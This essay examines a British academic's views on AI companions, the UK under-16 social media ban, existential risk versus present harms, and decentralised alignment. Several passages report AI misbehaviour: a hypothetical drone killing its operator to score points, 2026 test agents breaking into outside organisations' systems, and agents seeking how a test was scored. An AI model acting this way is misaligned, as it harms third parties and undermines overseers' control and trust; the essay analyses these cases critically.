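This leads to a dilemma, because users may feel let down if a companion keeps reminding them that it doesn't really care, but without reminders they may trust it with secrets they would otherwise have kept. The authors recommend reminders whenever a user tries to take a system beyond its intended role. That works for a tutor, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma for a companion, whose intended role is to seem caring.

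They also suggest that regulators could require companies to state publicly what role each system is for and how it makes money. Regular surveys would then show whether users see the role in the same way. For example, an AI tutor's role might be to encourage a pupil without becoming a friend. These ideas suit products with a single purpose better than ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything. A declared role would not have warned the Reddit users in *My Boyfriend is AI* who drifted into their relationships. A survey might detect the drift, but only after it had happened.

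The authors are also open to age limits, writing that a measure like Australia's minimum age for social media "may be necessary" for relationships between AI and young children. There is some reason for caution about older children too. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the think tank Autonomy, cites early evidence that companions may ease loneliness cheaply, along with studies that warn of dependency and a distorted idea of healthy relationships.

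### The social media ban for under-16s

In June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban social media platforms from serving children under 16. The announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), also set a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots. A month later Devlin called the social media ban "vibes-based rather than evidence-based" and suspected ministers of courting worried parents' votes.

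Her main evidence was a long-term study of 100,000 Australian children that, she said, "did not see the harms that are claimed". She didn't name it, but she probably meant *Social Media Use and Well-Being Across Adolescent Development* (2026), in which Singh and colleagues analysed three years of data on 100,991 pupils. Moderate users had the best wellbeing. The heaviest users did worse, and so did pupils who used no social media, especially older boys.

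The finding is a good reason to doubt that all social media use is bad for children, and it gives Devlin an argument against cutting them off entirely. But she overstated the result, because heavy use was associated with poorer wellbeing. The study also didn't test a ban, and it can't establish cause in either direction. A boy with no friends may have nobody to message, for example, and an unhappy girl may spend longer on her phone.

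Devlin also argued that children would easily get round a ban, as she said they had in Australia. She worried that those who have nobody to turn to at home and look for help online might end up in nastier parts of the internet. She spoke partly from experience, having grown up lonely in a small village in Northern Ireland before she made friends online. Constantin (2026), in *UK under-16 social media ban*, reported that some child-safety charities that had campaigned on the issue also thought a blanket ban could backfire.

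These two objections are in tension, because if a ban is very easy to evade, few isolated children will lose their support. Devlin could reply that children who evade the ban will move to less careful sites while more obedient children lose their support, and that may well happen. But then the ban would harm some children and be useless for others, which is a narrower criticism than saying it won't work. Keeping messaging apps open doesn't fully answer her concern, though, since an isolated child may have no friends to message.

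Devlin's privacy objection is that a platform can't exclude under-16s without checking everyone else's age. Private companies do much of this checking, sometimes by scanning faces. Devlin, a director of the Open Rights Group, fears that this could be an indirect way of weakening online privacy. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) partly addresses this concern. Many adults won't need a new check, because their account is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached or uses an email address that is already age-verified. But 16- and 17-year-olds are unlikely to meet those conditions, so the checks will fall most heavily on them.

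Devlin would change how the platforms work rather than impose a ban. She suggested altering the algorithms that choose what people see, ending infinite scroll so that feeds have a stopping point, and turning off autoplay. She also wants schools to teach children how AI systems work and how they can manipulate people. She thought ministers were reluctant to regulate the platforms because they didn't want to annoy the United States or drive away investment.

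Supporters of the ban can make their case without proving that social media harms the average child. They can point to children whom adults have groomed on these platforms, and to the years in which companies could have made the platforms safer. They can also argue that families can't solve the problem individually, because a 13-year-old without Instagram is left out if everyone else in the class has it. Unlike a better feed, a common age limit deals with this because it applies to the whole class.

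The policy is also popular. The government's consultation received more than 116,000 responses, and nine in ten parents supported a ban. Two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should stay off at least some platforms. This support is not evidence of harm, and consultations tend to attract people with strong opinions. But parents are more likely to enforce a rule at home if they support it.

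By December the government had moved closer to Devlin's position. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, and the rules take effect on 26 May 2027. The ban will cover platforms that show users other people's posts and have either an infinite feed or "persuasive features", such as likes and recommendation algorithms, alongside prominent ways to interact. The government expects these to include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Reddit. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, will publish the final list in May.

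Platforms can avoid the ban by dropping these features (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*), which gives companies a reason to make some of the changes Devlin asked for. Ministers also plan to turn autoplay off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds and to set overnight curfews that these teenagers can switch off. These plans partly address her complaint that a ban gives teenagers access to the whole internet all at once when they turn 16.

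She had also complained that Ofcom was slow and its fines trivial. Ofcom will get an extra £20 million next year and will be able to fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A 10% fine would hurt any company, but Ofcom has to be willing to impose it.

Anna Sabine of the Liberal Democrats called the ban "riddled with loopholes", because children could still scroll without an account and games such as Roblox had avoided age checks. Ministers say they will close the first loophole with further regulations by May. A platform can also comply by excluding users under 16 and keeping its infinite feed for everyone else, which many may find cheaper than the redesign for all users that Devlin's approach would require.

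## Existential risk, present harms and what UK AI policy should address

Devlin's complaint that ministers were acting on fear, not evidence, over the social media ban resembles one she made three years earlier about superintelligence. In late May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited London on a world tour and said superintelligence was the big threat that worried him. Newspapers were full of stories about AI wiping out humanity. The following month, in *Rogue Drones and Tall Tales*, Devlin treated the panic as science fiction and turned to the damage AI was already doing.

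### The argument of June 2023

Devlin wrote that AI was nowhere near superintelligence and might never reach it. She suspected a commercial motive behind calls to halt development, because a halt would protect whichever company was ahead. She also asked why the people signing these appeals hadn't worried while they were building the technology. In her view, stories about doom were crowding out stories about present harms. She concluded that Britain did need to regulate AI, but because of those harms rather than superintelligence.

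Some of the harms were familiar, such as discrimination by facial recognition systems, but others were less visible. AI companies outsource the labelling and moderation of their data to poorly paid "ghost workers", who may spend their days looking at hate speech and violent images. AI hardware needs rare earth minerals, which often come from poorer countries where miners work in hazardous conditions. A medium-sized data centre needs 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. If those are US gallons, that is about 1.4 million litres, roughly what 10,000 people in England use at home.

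These harms are real, but they are not all equally attributable to AI. Phones, cars and wind turbines also contain rare earths, and water use matters far more in a dry region than in a wet one. The link to AI is clearest for the labelling work, because companies commission it to build AI.

Devlin made one concession, writing that the government could "keep one eye on the distant future" as long as it dealt with present harms. Her disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is therefore about how much attention the risk should get. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely can still spend money on preventing it, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But she didn't specify how much attention she meant, so a minister could use the phrase to defend almost any budget.

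### The drone that killed its operator

In early June 2023 most British dailies reported on a US Air Force simulation that had never taken place. A colonel had described an AI-controlled drone that earned points for destroying targets, while a human operator sometimes told it to hold fire. In his account, the drone killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. He later said he had been describing a thought experiment.

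Devlin used the story to explain alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Suppose there are ten targets worth one point each, and the operator forbids four of them. A drone that obeys scores six, while one that kills the operator first scores ten. The scoring doesn't penalise killing the operator, so a system that only maximises points will do it, without anger or awareness. Devlin blamed the people who wrote the instructions and compared them to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

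This is a good explanation, though "badly worded" makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. In the colonel's account, the designers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. People rarely think of every bad way to reach a goal, and a system that searches widely will find some they missed.

The explanation also weakens the case for existential risk less than Devlin seems to have thought. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes that risk seriously, uses the Midas story himself. He worries that a badly specified goal will do more harm when a more capable system pursues it. Someone can laugh at robot uprisings, as Devlin does, and still share that worry. The important question is then how capable these systems will become, and how soon.

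### How near superintelligence is

Superintelligence has not arrived, but Devlin's claim that AI was nowhere near it has aged badly. By the end of 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Its abilities remain uneven. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its best public model matched or beat a human professional on about 41% of them. That is well short of exceeding people in nearly every field, but the best agent a year earlier managed only 2.5%.

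Devlin may still be right that superintelligence will never come, since progress could stall. Other academics shared her doubts in 2023. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one said that anyone predicting extinction should explain specifically how it would happen. That is a fair demand, and nobody has fully met it.

Events in 2026 showed part of the path. During security tests, AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside organisations' systems. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's agents mainly sought information about how the test was scored, which is uncomfortably similar to the drone's pursuit of points.

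Devlin's account of alignment fits these incidents well. None of them required a conscious machine, and human error played a part. But wording was only part of the problem. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. A careful person with the same briefing might have stopped to check. The break-ins were also far less serious than extinction. They show that agents can go beyond what their makers intended, but not that people would be unable to stop them.

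Such break-ins also blur the distinction between present harms and existential risk, on which Devlin's argument depends. A break-in is a present harm to the organisation that suffers it and a warning about more capable agents. A government that followed her advice and regulated only present harms would now have to regulate break-ins, but it would be acting after the damage. Acting afterwards is often good enough for a biased algorithm, which a court or regulator can order a company to withdraw, but it would be no use against an irreversible harm.

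In July 2026 Devlin told Byline Times that generative AI, which produces text and images, was "a solution looking for a problem". She contrasted it with older machine learning, which improves maps and medical imaging. She accepted that large language models help with documents that must meet a set specification, but stressed that they produce what is plausible, whether or not it is true.

This objection applies less well to programming and mathematics, where people can check the output. If a model invents a step in a proof, a proof-checking program rejects it, so making things up does less damage. The objection is stronger for an unrequested AI summary above a page of search results, which most readers will not check. Devlin also pointed out that the large technology companies were losing money on AI. That raises doubts about their business plans, but a product can be useful even if it costs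 more to run than it earns.

### Who gains from the warnings

Devlin's suspicion of the companies was reasonable. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme, and an established company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can. The best-known appeal of 2023, an open letter that March, supports her suspicion less well. It asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A pause at that level would have left OpenAI in front, but Altman didn't sign the letter.

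It fits the academics much less well. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed that one, but so did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had also signed the March letter, and he did not run an AI company whose lead a pause would protect. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

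Devlin's question about why they hadn't spoken sooner has some merit, since both men's research made the technology possible. Both have answered that it advanced much faster than they expected, which is a believable reason for changing their minds.

A commercial motive wouldn't make a warning false. Locksmiths profit from fear of burglars, but burglary is still a real risk. The motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to sell.

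### Whether the warnings distract

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

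The UK government's 2023 survey *Public attitudes to data and AI* similarly found that people widely recognised existential risks, probably because of publicity at the time, and were also widely worried about losing jobs to AI.

This is strong evidence against one version of Devlin's claim, that fear of extinction drives out people's other worries. But her article was mostly about what newspapers print and what governments choose to work on, which the experiments didn't test. Newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, so attention to one risk can leave less for another even if readers can worry about both.

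Devlin's later remarks also count against her. In July 2026 she told Byline Times that the story about extinction had "moved on" and that job losses had replaced it. She was right about job losses. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that nearly six in ten people agreed with a prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But she also said that water use and hidden labour still never came to the forefront. If people kept overlooking them after the panic about extinction had faded, the panic was probably not the main reason, since people see the chatbot and not the supply chain whatever else is in the news.

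As a judgement about the risk itself, "moved on" was badly timed, because the break-ins became public over that summer.

### The Bletchley Park summit

The best evidence that existential risk captured the British government's attention is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It dealt with the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) notes that the declaration signed there began with existing uses and harms before turning to frontier AI, on which the countries committed to further work. The summit also led to agreement on testing advanced models before release, and to a new AI Safety Institute in Britain.

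Critics objected to the guest list as well as the subject. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, defended the prime minister's ambition but acknowledged complaints about "a narrow cast list" and a gloomy focus. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who later wrote a report with Devlin, said in PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* that ministers might care more about being seen to take part than about asking the questions that matter to people. He added that ministers had listened to some early criticism. The final list included 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry.

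Devlin seems to have made no public statement about the summit. She does not appear in King's College London's *Expectations for the AI Safety Summit* (2023) or in its later page of reactions, *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the latter, her colleague Juan Grigera called the summit a missed opportunity because it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. His view resembles what Devlin had written in June.

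Ministers set up the institute that came out of the summit, now called the AI Security Institute, to study frontier AI. It also produced the figure Devlin quotes for the share of people who use chatbots for emotional purposes every day, which is some of the better British evidence on a present concern. This complicates the claim that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms.

### Consent and the feeling of inevitability

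Devlin now talks less about superintelligence than about control over ordinary AI. She criticises technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. In her October column *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) wrote that this belief hides the decisions people make and the power that lets them do so. Companies build AI into phones and workplaces, switch it on by default, and tell everyone to adopt it or be left behind.

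In 2023 Devlin distrusted campaigners' appeals for a pause in AI development. But the campaigners share her premise that progress is not inevitable, since they would not ask for a pause they thought impossible.

Devlin wants people to be able to choose when AI is applied to them, how it interacts with them, and when to opt out. She also wants "critical AI literacy", the kind of teaching she proposed for schools. Her evidence that the public shares her frustration comes from *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), for which the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults from 12 to 15 June 2026.

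According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of respondents deliberately limited their use of AI, and 70% thought avoiding it would be difficult or impossible. The most common reason for limiting use was concern about privacy and security (29%), followed by preferring to work in the usual way (22%). Generation Z used AI more regularly than millennials and baby boomers, but was also more likely to limit its use. A respondent quoted in Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* used AI every day and wished it didn't exist.

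The survey also found that the share of people who thought AI had more risks than benefits had risen from 48% in October 2023 to 52%. The earlier figure probably comes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, for which Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults that month. If so, the 95% margin of error on the change is:

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,090 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 2,055) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

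A four-point rise only just exceeds that. The published percentages are rounded, so the actual rise in the samples could be as small as three points. Pollsters also weight their data to match the population, which usually widens the margin. If weighting cut the effective sample sizes by a sixth, the margin would reach four points. A real shift is more likely given that the share who saw more benefits than risks also fell, from 38% to 34%. The gap between the two views therefore grew by eight points, from 10 to 18, and the margin on that change is about 6.7. Opinion has probably become slightly more negative, but two polls can't show whether the change was steady.

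The 2023 survey is also awkward for Devlin because she argues that the public should have more say over AI, and most British respondents wanted powerful AI tested. In Britain, 76% wanted independent experts to do this testing, and 62% supported a government-backed safety institute.

Consent is also a poor remedy for several of the harms she listed in 2023. Letting users opt out doesn't help content moderators or families living beside data centres. Devlin's column also offers collective remedies, including copyright lawsuits, protests and consumer boycotts. Boycotts are the weakest of these because, by her own figures, 70% of people find AI hard or impossible to avoid.

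### Whose values a model follows

In 2023 Devlin described alignment as a matter of giving an order properly. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) ask who gets to give that order. Developers commonly align a language model by having people judge its answers and training it to produce more of what those people prefer. This makes the model more pleasant to use but also narrows its answers towards the preferences of a small group. The developer decides who is in that group and what counts as helpful or harmful.

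Consultation alone doesn't change this. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its models, but adopted only one of the principles they voted for. Peter and Devlin therefore want to move some of the power elsewhere. They argue that alignment should suit a particular use, leave room for disagreement, and give the people it affects a real part in it. They illustrate this with two invented examples.

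One proposal is a chatbot that advises voters. Public bodies or other trusted organisations would run it, and political parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design it. It would draw on approved sources and set out a range of reasonable views. Peter and Devlin reject tailoring advice to each voter's politics because it could create echo chambers. The narrowing effect of ordinary alignment might even help here, by giving everyone consistent answers.

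The other is a video game whose characters talk freely. A community would cheaply train a small add-on that stores only the changes to a shared model. It would license the add-on to game studios and could withdraw it if a storyline was insulting. Communities wouldn't have to agree with one another, and dissenters could leave and make their own version.

Both examples are vulnerable to powerful interests. Peter and Devlin accept that a central authority may have to settle disputes about the voting chatbot, and a governing party would have good reason to seek influence over that authority. In the game, a studio that disliked a community's terms could use the unmodified model or license a splinter group's version. The right to withdraw matters only if the law or the players make studios ask for permission. Peter and Devlin also acknowledge that many communities lack the money and skills to take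 part, that studios might still have to moderate groups that promote violence, and that the scheme is untested.

The scheme also does not help solve the control problem. Communities disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion, but hardly any want agents that break into other people's computers. If communities can retrain the models, other people can also retrain them to remove the safeguards.

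### Her demands and British law

Data protection and equality law already apply to AI, so Devlin exaggerates when she writes in her column that there is "no regulation to stop" the big technology companies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can fine a company £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Devlin's complaint that it moves slowly is better founded.

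She is also right that the law doesn't give people the kind of consent she wants, which is a choice beforehand. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A company can often rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, which lets it use the data without asking and leaves people to object. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on important decisions made entirely by software, while keeping people's right to challenge a decision afterwards and have a human review it.

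In June 2025, the government and a group of technology companies promised to train 7.5 million workers to use AI by 2030. Devlin's idea of AI literacy also includes knowing when to refuse to use it.

The government's main promise on AI legislation followed different priorities from hers. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it promised to seek requirements for companies developing the most powerful models. Such a law could help prevent failures like the one behind the 2026 break-ins, but it would do little for ghost workers, most of whom live abroad. The most relevant British law for them is the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which requires large companies to publish a yearly statement on forced labour in their supply chains. The Act covers only the worst abuses, not low pay or disturbing work, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.
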